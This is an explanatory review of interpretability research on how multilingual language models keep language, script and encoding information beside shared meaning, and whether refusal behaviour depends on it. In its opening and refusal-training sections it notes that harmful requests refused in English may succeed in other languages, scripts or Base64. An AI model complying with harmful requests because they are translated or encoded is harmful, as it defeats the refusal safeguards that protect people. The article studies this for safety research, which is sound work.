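# Language, script and encoding information in language models' representations of meaning, and its effect on safety behaviour

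## Meaning, language and surface form inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. Most current models handle many languages with a single set of weights. When such a model processes an English sentence and its French translation, the numbers that represent the two sentences become similar, but not identical, in the middle of the network. Traces of the language, alphabet and spelling usually remain, and researchers have spent several years studying what these traces do. Some have an obvious use, because the model has to keep track of which language to answer in. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply with the same request in another language, another alphabet or a simple code, but it is unclear whether these traces are the reason.

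The surface form of a text is its language, script, encoding and spelling. Its meaning is what stays the same when a competent translator or transcriber changes them. Puns and untranslatable words blur this distinction, but it works well enough for plain news sentences and short requests.

### From text to hidden states

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, while a word from a language with little training text may take several. The model looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, in a table and works only with vectors from then on. An embedding has hundreds of numbers in a small model and thousands or even tens of thousands in a large one.

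Serbian shows how much depends on this first step, because people write it in two alphabets. The word for "cat" is *mačka* in Latin letters and *мачка* in Cyrillic, and a fixed rule converts any text between the alphabets without loss. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) reports that the two versions of a sentence share no tokens at all in Gemma, Google's family of open models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) counts the tokens in 300 professionally translated sentences and reports an average of 26.3 per sentence in English, 39.5 in Latin-script Serbian and 45.0 in Cyrillic. The model therefore starts from different vectors, and a different number of them, for each script, and its layers have to produce anything the two versions come to have in common.

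Those layers form a stack, 62 high in the largest Gemma 3 model. Each has an attention block, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position by itself. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

x(next layer) = x + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Its value for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a final matrix, the unembedding, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. It then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

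Elhage and colleagues point out that because layers add to the residual stream, information stays there until a later layer actively deletes it. They saw hints that a few components do this by writing out the negative of what they read. A sentence in Cyrillic differs from the same sentence in Latin script from the first layer on, so information about the script could reach the final layers simply because nothing removed it.

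### Language, script and encoding

Language identity, script and encoding are three parts of surface form that are easily confused. Language identity is the information about which language a text is in, or which language the answer should be in. These can differ, as when a request in English asks for a French translation. A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Devanagari, in which Hindi is usually written. An encoding is a rule for rewriting text in other symbols so that the content can be recovered. For example, Base64, a standard encoding for data in email and web pages, writes every three bytes as four characters from a set of 64, so "cat" becomes "Y2F0".

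| Pair | Language | Script | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat / chat (French) | changes | same | same |
| мачка / mačka (Serbian) | same | changes | same |
| बिल्ली / billi (Hindi) | same | changes | same |
| cat / Y2F0 (Base64) | same | same | changes |

All eight entries mean "cat". The Hindi row matters because many claims to have found "the Hindi part" of a model rest on experiments that used only Hindi written in Devanagari. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, searched Llama and Gemma models for units that respond selectively to one language. They found that Hindi in Latin letters activates a largely different set from Hindi in Devanagari, so a unit that seems to detect Hindi may be detecting the script. Serbian gives a cleaner comparison because both its scripts are in everyday use and well represented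 in training data, whereas Hindi converted into Latin letters by a program is less natural text.

### Convergence of meaning

The best-known evidence that meaning converges comes from Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and ran both versions through four models: Llama-2 and Llama-3, whose dominant language is English; Baichuan-2, whose dominant language is Chinese; and BLOOM, which has no dominant language. For each sentence they kept the hidden state at the last token, layer by layer, and computed the cosine similarity between the English state and the Chinese one. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

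cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Translations reached values above 0.8. Raw values are hard to interpret in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the team also subtracted the average similarity of sentences that were not translations of each other. Translations were clearly above that baseline only in the middle layers. Near the input and output, the model represented the two languages differently.

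The name comes from neuroscience, where the "semantic hub" is a region thought to integrate meaning from the different senses. Wu and colleagues also found similar patterns for computer code, images and sound. BLOOM showed the effect too, which suggests that English dominance does not cause it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) supports this with a small model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese and no English, whose middle layers also formed a shared space.

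Wu and colleagues tested whether the shared space affects what a model writes. They tried to change the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text by taking the difference between Llama-3's hidden states for the English words "Good" and "Bad" and adding it to the model's middle layers. The average sentiment of Spanish continuations rose from 0.143 to 0.159 and that of Chinese ones from 0.178 to 0.179, with standard deviations of about 0.03 across ten runs. These effects look weaker than the consistent success the paper reports. Their experiment on code is more persuasive. In Python, the function "range" takes either an end point alone or a start and an end. Adding the difference between the output vectors for the English words "start" and "end" made Llama-2 switch from the first form to the second in up to 67 percent of 159 cases.

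*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) summarises earlier literature showing that representations of translations are most alike in the middle layers, and that language-specific information persists there beside the shared content. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports that language identity can be recovered at every layer. The surface-form residue is the information about surface form that remains where meaning has converged.

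### Two cats and two dogs

Two hidden states can be almost the same, yet the language can still be identified from them every time. How this works can be seen in an invented model with three numbers per word.

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (10, 0, 1) | (10, 0, −1) |
| dog | (0, 10, 1) | (0, 10, −1) |

Each of these vectors has a squared length of 101. The two translations of "cat" have a dot product of 100 − 1 = 99, so their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. The two English words have a dot product of 1, so their similarity is 1/101, or about 0.01. By the measure used in the semantic hub experiment, this model has nearly merged the two languages. But the third coordinate still identifies the language without error, because it is positive for every English word and negative for every French one. It has little effect on the similarity because it makes up only about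 one percent of each vector's squared length.

An experiment in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) comes close to a full-size version of this toy model. When the tokens of a second language were indistinguishable from their English counterparts, knowledge passed between the languages, but the model could not tell which language it was producing. The experimenters then let matching tokens share only part of their embedding and reserved the remaining dimensions for the language. With 90 percent of the dimensions shared, the model retained 76 percent of the knowledge-transfer score it had reached with complete merging; with 99 percent shared, it retained 83 percent. A few dimensions are therefore enough to mark the language when they are deliberately reserved for it, but the experiment does not show whether ordinary training produces such an arrangement.

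### The research tools

A probe is a simple classifier trained to recover a property, such as the language, from hidden states. Probes are usually linear, which means they compute a weighted sum of the coordinates and check whether the sum exceeds a threshold. In the toy model, a probe needs only the sign of the third coordinate. A successful probe is evidence that the information is present in an accessible form, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe can instead detect something that merely correlates with the property, and that a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

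The logit lens applies a model's unembedding to a hidden state from the middle of the network, as though that layer were the last, and lists the words closest to that state. With Llama-3 and Chinese text, Wu and colleagues found that between layers 17 and 31 the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word itself. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) gives a reason to hesitate before concluding from such results, as many people have, that models "think in English". It compared the logit lens with a second method, which identifies the language whose cluster of hidden states a given state falls into, and found that the logit lens leaned further towards English. A state can fall in the French cluster and still decode as an English word, because the lens shows only what the unembedding would produce from the state, not everything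 the state contains.

Steering means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model generates text. In the toy model, adding (0, 0, −2) to the English "cat" gives the French one. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, similarly steered Swallow, a version of Llama-2 with further training in Japanese. For 30 English–Japanese word pairs, they averaged the change in the hidden state between layer 26 and layer 40. When they added this average to the state at layer 26, the top words under the logit lens switched from English to Japanese. The average change was large in only a few dimensions. It also includes everything else those fourteen layers do, so calling those dimensions "language" is a guess, though a reasonable one. Steering shows that a direction is enough to change the output, but not whether the model relies on that direction when nobody interferes.

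Ablation tests whether a model relies on a particular direction, feature or whole component. The experimenter removes it, typically by setting it to zero or to its average value, and observes what stops working. If the third coordinate of the toy model is set to zero, the two words for "cat" have the same vector, and any later step that depends on the language must fail.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies one internal value from the first run into the same place in the second, and checks whether the second output moves towards the first. If it does, that value encodes a difference between the inputs that affects the output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ranks patching and ablation as the strongest evidence of cause, but notes that each component needs its own run of the model and that the intervention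 may create artefacts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that reconstructs a hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Karne's study of 300 sentences used SAEs with 16,384 features, of which 10 to 20 are typically active at a time. A feature often responds to something a person can name, such as food or a particular language, so SAEs are useful for finding candidates to test. However, the reconstruction is imperfect, and the original model may not depend on the features the SAE finds.

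Jaccard overlap is the size of two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union. If two sentences activate 15 features each and have 10 in common, the union has 20 features and the overlap is 0.5. Karne found an average overlap across layers of 0.39 between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 between unrelated sentences. The measure shows what share of the active features two texts have in common, but not how strongly each feature responds or whether it affects the output.

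### Refusal training and the four claims

After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with building a weapon. In a second round, developers collect harmful requests, pair them with answers that decline, and adjust the model's weights until it gives such answers itself. They usually add reinforcement learning, in which people or another model score the responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. They also include harmless requests, since the model might otherwise learn to decline everything. The model thus learns which requests to decline from examples, each written in a particular language and script. It could learn to respond to the meaning of a request, the form in which it is written, or both.

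Statements about surface form inside a model can then amount to any of four claims:

1. Surface form is readable. One can recover the language or script of a text from the hidden state.
2. Surface form is separable from meaning. One can remove or change it and leave the meaning as it was.
3. The model uses it. The information affects what the model does, for instance which language it answers in.
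4. Safety behaviour uses it. The information affects whether the model refuses a harmful request.

Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the next. For example, language can be readable without being separable from meaning. Suppose a simple model represents each word with a single number: 1 for the English "cat", 2 for the English "dog", 11 for the French "dog" and 12 for the French "cat". Anything above 6 is French, so the language is perfectly readable. But "cat" needs a shift of 11 to become French and "dog" a shift of 9, so no single shift translates both, and deleting the number removes the animal along with the language. A milder version of this problem occurs in real models. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) measured how well Hindi and Arabic in their own scripts can be distinguished from the same languages in Latin letters inside a model. In Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model,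 probes scored highly in most layers, but two geometric measures showed the scripts separating only in the later ones. The paper suggests that the probes may have overfitted, in which case their high scores in the early layers are weak evidence even that the script is readable there.

A model may not use information even when it is separable. In the toy model, the third coordinate can pass through every layer unchanged and still not affect the output, because the output matrix gives it no weight. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a model answered incorrectly, a linear probe on its last layer still recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies networks that solve Sudoku and mazes. Probes found the puzzles' constraints in the hidden states, but removing the directions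 the probes had identified did about as much damage as the random controls.

An older method, amnesic probing, makes this kind of removal a routine test by deleting the information a probe found and then measuring the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) restates the method's main lesson, that a probe's accuracy need not track the importance of what it detects, and adds a condition from later work that the deletion must remove all of the targeted information and nothing else. For surface form, removing nothing else is the hard part, because it presupposes claim 2. If an ablation removes some of the meaning along with the language, the model's behaviour will change whether or not the language mattered.

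The last step, from showing that a model uses the information to showing that its safety behaviour uses it, is probably the easiest to get wrong. A model could use the third coordinate to choose between "cat" and "chat" but decide whether to refuse from the other two alone. A difference in refusal rates between languages does not settle the question either. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 6 for harmfulness, and a request scores 10 in English but only 4 in another language because the model interprets that language less accurately. The model will refuse in English and comply in the other language, even though its refusal rule does not use the language.

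## Theoretical reasons for surface form to survive

There are three reasons to expect a model to retain information about a sentence's language and spelling, although it could in principle discard this and represent only the meaning. The model needs the language and script to predict the next token, its layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, and two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same hidden state. Only the first is a reason to expect the model to use the information.

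### Predicting the next token

Training penalises a model by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Suppose a model reading Serbian has worked out that the next word means "cat" but has not retained which alphabet the text uses. If both alphabets are equally common in the training data, the best it can do is give *mačka* and *мачка* a probability of one half each, for a loss of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. A model that has retained the alphabet can reduce this loss to zero. Serbian writers rarely switch alphabets within a text, so a model without this information would incur the loss at almost every word.

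*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the general form of this argument. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing B helps to predict A. If a model compresses its context into a summary, then

I(next token; context) = I(next token; summary) + I(next token; context | summary)

The last term is the predictive information that the summary has lost, which no later processing of the summary can recover. In the Serbian example, it is one bit. These amounts are small. Identifying one of a hundred equally likely languages takes only 6.6 bits, so a model can encode the language and still represent translations almost identically.

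The summary here is the last-layer hidden state at the last position, from which the model makes its prediction. The argument does not require any other particular state to contain the script. A middle-layer state could lack it entirely if an earlier token's state still holds it and a later attention block copies it over. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, observed something similar in a model trained to fill in masked words. Information about a token's identity declined through the lower layers at that token's position, then rose again in the top two, presumably because the model recovered it from the surrounding tokens. In a left-to-right model, by contrast, information about the current token kept falling with depth while information about the next one grew. Next-token training therefore favours information that predicts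 the continuation, which includes the script but may not include a typing error ten words back.

It also favours the language of the answer over the language of the question. If an English request asks for a reply in French, the model has to keep representing that the reply should be in French, but the fact that the request was in English is much less useful. Similarly, if a model replies in plain English to a Base64 request, information about the encoding is of little use once the request has been decoded.

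### Adding to the residual stream

The original embedding stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, but it can be recovered only if later layers mostly don't write to its directions. Otherwise, the embedding can't be separated from what the layers added, just as knowing that two numbers add up to 7 isn't enough to identify them. Its share of the total also tends to shrink, because the residual stream grows with depth, as *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) points out.

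Models do remove some of what earlier layers wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove the output of earlier heads. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence more relevant to spelling. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into the fragments "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". At the last fragment of words split this way, the accuracy of linear probes in identifying that fragment and the ones before it fell rapidly in the early layers, while other tokens showed no such drop. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the fragments as it assembles them into a word.

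This is good evidence that input information does not simply persist. It is weaker evidence that information about the language disappears, because the study covered only English words, and a state that no longer encodes the word "astern" may still be recognisable as English.

Some newer designs do not use plain addition. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes attention residuals, in which each layer receives a weighted average of the embedding and the outputs of earlier layers. One layer can give the embedding almost no weight and a later layer can restore that weight, so the argument from addition does not apply to these models in its simple form.

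### The injectivity theorem

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in almost all standard left-to-right transformers, the map from prompts to hidden states is injective, meaning that different prompts always produce different hidden states.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and at least one attention head per block. The components must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point; the exponential function and GELU, a common activation function, both qualify. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a fixed number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, for all prompts s and s′,

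s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

where θ is the trained weights and r is the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

To prove this, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, for instance by making an attention head copy the first differing token to the last position. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different hidden states with probability one. The number of prompt pairs is finite, so the same holds for all pairs at once. Gradient steps stretch and bend the space of weights but almost never flatten it, so training does not make the hidden states of any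 two prompts coincide either.

Exceptions are easy to build by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding, so that swapping them does not change the model's computation. The experiment described earlier did this by making the tokens of two languages indistinguishable, and the model no longer tracked which language it was producing.

### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote a procedure, SipIt, that reconstructs a prompt from one layer's hidden states at all positions. Each state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so SipIt can work from left to right. At the first position, it runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. A prompt of T tokens takes at most T × V attempts, where V is the vocabulary size, and in practice far fewer, because SipIt uses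 gradients to choose which candidates to try first. Given the states of a Serbian sentence, SipIt should recover the alphabet as well as the words, since the Latin tokens would not reproduce the states of the Cyrillic ones.

On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. The team also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no identical pairs, using a distance threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, which gave 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no identical pairs.

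None of these tests compared translations or the same text in two scripts. SipIt also needs the state at every position. The last state alone identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work.

### Numerical precision

The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round, so two states that differ in theory can be stored as the same numbers. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) had already proved that, if positional information fades with distance, the final states of a sequence and a copy with its last token repeated once more become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. In Gemma 7B, the final states for two such strings of ones were nearly as close as the number format could represent at a length of about 50. This result is compatible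 with the theorem because the distance between the states can keep shrinking without reaching zero.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, worked out how much rounding injectivity can survive. If no state moves by as much as half the smallest distance between two states, all of them stay distinct. Tests on Llama-3 and Qwen models found no identical states at ordinary precision or after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they had rounded the model's weights and not its hidden states. von Strauss also notes that the guarantee about training may fail when the optimiser clips or rounds its updates, as real training runs often do.

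Rounding probably erases little information about language and script. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared two common 16-bit number formats in TinyLlama and found that the hidden states differed by less than 1.3 percent of their length at every layer. Translations in the semantic hub experiment had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.8, and two equally long vectors with that similarity differ by about 63 percent of their length (√(2 − 2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63). Language accounts for only part of that difference, but that part would have to be very small to be lost in rounding.

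### What distinct states leave open

If every prompt has its own hidden state, someone with unlimited time could list all the prompts with their states and use the list to look up the surface form behind any state, including its language. They could look up every other property of the prompt the same way, even whether its number of letters is even. But a linear probe, or the next layer, may not be able to read these properties from the state. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains the distinction through usable information, which depends on the observer. For example, an encrypted text keeps all its information, but a reader without the key can use little of it.

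The model may also ignore information that is easy to read. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* defines a ratio that helps here:

routing efficiency = I(property; output) / I(property; hidden state)

Injectivity fixes the denominator at its maximum, because it means the hidden state contains all the information in the prompt. It doesn't usefully limit the numerator. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem in which any change of spelling also changes the model's output probabilities at least slightly. But a change in the tenth decimal place would satisfy the extended theorem, and a change that small would almost never alter a word of the answer.

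An experiment in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) suggests that a model can lose part of its internal representation with little effect on its output. Bell deleted 128 directions from the middle layer of Mistral-7B, choosing those along which small changes most affected the model's loss. Across the ten models in the study, directions chosen this way accounted for about as much of the distance between prompts as a random set of the same size would. Deleting them from Mistral-7B nevertheless shifted the next-token distribution by only 0.06 nats (about 0.09 bits). In GPT-2 models, however, deleting the chosen directions did more damage than deleting all the others. An average over ordinary English text could also hide a direction that matters only when the language of the answer is uncertain.

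### What linear erasure guarantees

Amnesic probing depends on a reliable way to delete a property from hidden states. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives an exact account of what deletion can achieve against linear probes. No linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. This holds for all convex losses, which include the standard ones for training probes. The eraser that achieves it with the smallest mean squared change is

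r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average state, W rescales the space so that the states vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For two languages, the eraser removes a single direction. In the three-number model of cats and dogs, the averages are (5, 5, 1) for English and (5, 5, −1) for French, and the eraser sets the third coordinate to zero.

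Later layers might rebuild an erased property, so the method was also applied to every layer in turn, with each eraser fitted to states that the previous ones had already changed. Removing part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser, which disturbs the states more than necessary, raised the loss to 3.24, so using it alone would have led to a large overestimate of how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

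The guarantee covers only linear probes, and later layers are not linear. Suppose a model represents requests with two numbers:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Harmless request | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Both languages average (0, 0), so LEACE removes nothing. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every English request and −1 for every French one, and a feed-forward block can learn to compute a product. Real hidden states can retain even more such traces, because they have thousands of dimensions, and removing one direction keeps two prompts distinct unless they differed only along that direction. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can stop every nonlinear predictor from recovering a property without doing other damage, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

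The same table shows a problem for safety experiments. Among the harmful requests alone, a linear probe can identify the language perfectly from the second number. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each class of the task. An experimenter who erased language from a mixture of harmful and harmless requests and saw no change in refusals could wrongly conclude that refusal does not depend on language.

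## Reading the language from hidden states

The theory explains why a model might keep information about language, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple classifier can find it. Several teams have looked for it layer by layer, and their results seem to conflict. In a small Llama model, the language of a sentence can be read almost without error at every layer. In several larger models, the middle layers group sentences by meaning and mix the languages together. In Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, the accuracy of a language probe drops from nearly 100 percent to 40 percent in the middle layers. The teams measured different things, which explains most but not all of the conflict.

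### Distance to each language's average

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, studied Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. They used 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. For every sentence and layer they averaged the hidden states of all tokens into one vector, and for every language they averaged the sentence vectors into a centroid. They then found the centroid nearest to each sentence by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. These are the percentages of sentences nearest to their own language's centroid:

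| Layer | Portuguese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.90 | 99.16 | 99.45 |
| 8 | 99.68 | 98.37 | 99.13 |
| 16 | 99.11 | 99.88 | 99.88 |

The lowest figure in any layer was 96.5 percent, for Spanish in layer 2. With transcripts of TED talks instead of parliamentary debates, the lowest was 92.1 percent, for French in layer 3.

Martins and Dunn's percentages don't establish their conclusion that language, more than content, organises the hidden states in every layer. The sentences are translations of each other, so the three centroids average over the same content and differ only in language. In the three-number model of cats and dogs, the centroids are (5, 5, 1) for English and (5, 5, −1) for French. The English "cat", (10, 0, 1), has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the English centroid and 0.68 with the French one. The test therefore assigns every word to the right language,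 even though the two words for "cat" have almost the same vector. Martins and Dunn also standardised the vectors in each layer. If this gave every dimension the same spread, as it usually does, it enlarged any small dimension that marks the language.

They also collected 70 strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). Most were nearest the Portuguese centroid in layers 1 to 3 and nearest the Spanish one in layers 4 to 14, except in layer 8, where 77 percent were nearest the Portuguese one. Martins and Dunn see this as a skew towards Spanish. But at layer 15 every string was nearest the French centroid, including those that followed an unmistakably Spanish or Portuguese sentence. The centroids came from parliamentary speeches and the strings from short news sentences, so style may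 have affected the strings' positions more than language did. The figures of about 99 percent apply only to sentences from the same source as the centroids.

In a more informative variation on this experiment, Martins and Dunn put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each ambiguous string, then averaged the hidden states of the string's tokens only. These tokens were identical in all three conditions, so any difference between their states had to come from the context. The states shifted towards the language of the context, most of all for French, and more in the middle layers than in the first and last. The Spanish and French context sentences both meant "there's no way out", so their content does not explain why they had different effects. The states therefore reflected the language of the passage as well as the spelling of the tokens.

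Martins and Dunn trained a classifier on about a million sentences in over 200 languages. They scored it by F1, which combines how many of a language's sentences the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that language. The average F1 was 0.91 at layer 1, fell to 0.88 by layer 6 and stayed at 0.88 or 0.89 up to the last layer. For Spanish, F1 rose from 0.93 to 0.97 in the middle layers.

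### Grouping by language or by meaning

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, asked whether a hidden state lies closer to other sentences in its own language or to translations of the same sentence. They translated a set of queries into several languages and grouped the hidden states in two ways, by language and by query. For each grouping they computed the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a set of points falls into given groups. Let a be the average distance from a state x to the other members of its group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

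s(x) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 if the state's own group is tight and far from the others, and negative if another group is closer on average. Averaging s(x) over all states gives a score S for the layer. Yang and colleagues define the semantic bottleneck as the layer where grouping by query beats grouping by language by the widest margin:

bottleneck = the layer l that maximises S_query(l) − S_language(l)

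In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score for language starts high, falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the output. The score for queries starts low, rises in the middle layers and then falls. The gap between the two scores is widest at layer 14 of 32, the bottleneck. In seven Llama and Qwen models with 28 to 64 layers, the bottleneck was between 44 and 68 percent of the way up. Replacing the GPT-4o translations with ones from Google Translate or NLLB, an open translation model, made little difference. Yang and colleagues then used the bottleneck layer for safety training.

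The cats and dogs example shows how a probe can still read the language despite this result. In straight-line distance, each word is 2 away from its translation and about 14.2 away from both words for the other animal. Grouping by meaning gives a silhouette score of 0.86 and grouping by language gives −0.42, so the toy model looks like an extreme semantic bottleneck. A linear probe still identifies the language every time from the third coordinate, because it can ignore the other dimensions, while the silhouette score uses distances over all of them.

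Something similar seems to happen in a real model. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the output language, reports that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identify the language with over 99 percent accuracy from layer 14 onward. Yang and colleagues had identified layer 14 of the same model as its semantic bottleneck. The two teams used different texts and may number the layers slightly differently, but it seems unlikely that either difference would let probes reach 99 percent accuracy if the bottleneck contained no language information.

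Silhouette scores also depend on which languages and queries the experimenters include, because b is measured to the nearest other group. Adding Portuguese to a set that contains Spanish lowers the score for language even if the model has not changed. The shape of a curve across layers is therefore more meaningful than its height.

### Separability, discrimination and segregation

Work on speech offers a useful vocabulary here. de Seyssel, Chi and Aldeneh (2026), in *Language Discrimination Improves Linguistic Learning in Multilingual Speech Models*, trained HuBERT, a model that learns from audio without transcripts, on equal amounts of English and French. They measured three properties:

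| Property | What it means | Measure | No language information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | the language is recoverable at all | error of a linear probe | 50% | under 1% |
| Discrimination | distances tell the languages apart | error on triplets of recordings | 50% | 27.0% |
| Segregation | each language has its own neighbourhoods | probability that neighbours share a language | 0.5 | 0.51 |

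The triplet test uses two recordings in one language and a third in the other. An error occurs when a recording is closer to the one in the other language than to the one in its own. The HuBERT model made this error about a quarter of the time, although a probe could identify the language almost perfectly. A model can also discriminate between languages well without strongly segregating them. When de Seyssel and colleagues added a language classifier to the training, the triplet error fell to 5.2 percent, but the neighbour probability rose only to 0.52.

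In these terms, Martins and Dunn measured separability, because choosing the nearest centroid amounts to using a linear classifier. Yang and colleagues measured something closer to segregation.

In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025) tried to identify 204 languages from averaged hidden states of Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier compares a state with 40,800 labelled examples and takes a vote among the closest 256. The F1 scores below are out of 100, and the similarities are averages over seven collections of translations.

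| Layer | Similarity of translations | Linear probe F1 | Nearest-neighbour F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.59 | 94.2 | 83.7 |
| Middle | 0.92 | 91.8 | 55.3 |
| Last | 0.37 | 92.5 | 71.7 |

In the middle layer, translations move close together and sentences in different languages become neighbours, but a linear probe for language loses only about two points. The nearest-neighbour scores alone would probably be read as showing that much of the language information disappears there, and the probe scores alone as showing almost no change. This is the best direct evidence that the two results are compatible, since both come from the same averaged states of one small model. The sentences were translations of each other, so the probe could not succeed by recognising topics. Martins and Dunn's classifier lacks this safeguard because its training text mixed news, Wikipedia and religious writing.

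Lopo and colleagues ran the same tests on LaBSE, a sentence encoder trained to give translations the same vector. In its last layer, the nearest-neighbour score fell to 3.9, but the linear probe still reached 70.9, so the vectors still carried information about language.

### Tokens and languages

Averaging hidden states over a sentence makes its language easier to identify. Suppose a single token's state falls on the correct side of the boundary between two languages 69 percent of the time, because the noise is twice as large as the signal. If the noise is independent from token to token, averaging 25 tokens divides it by five and raises that figure to 99.4 percent. The gain is smaller in practice because tokens in a sentence are not independent, but a near-perfect score on averages still does not mean that each token's state identifies the language clearly.

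*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) describes a probe on one randomly chosen token per sentence in BLOOM-560M. Its accuracy was high in the final layers but dipped in the middle ones, more sharply than Lopo and colleagues found with averages. Another common choice is the last token. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that vectors computed from last tokens steer a model less well than vectors computed from averages, and suggests that position and final punctuation distort the last-token vectors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) adds that states at intermediate tokens have their own averages and spread, so a probe trained on them would find a different direction from one trained on last tokens. The choice of token position can therefore affect what an experiment detects as well as how noisy it is.

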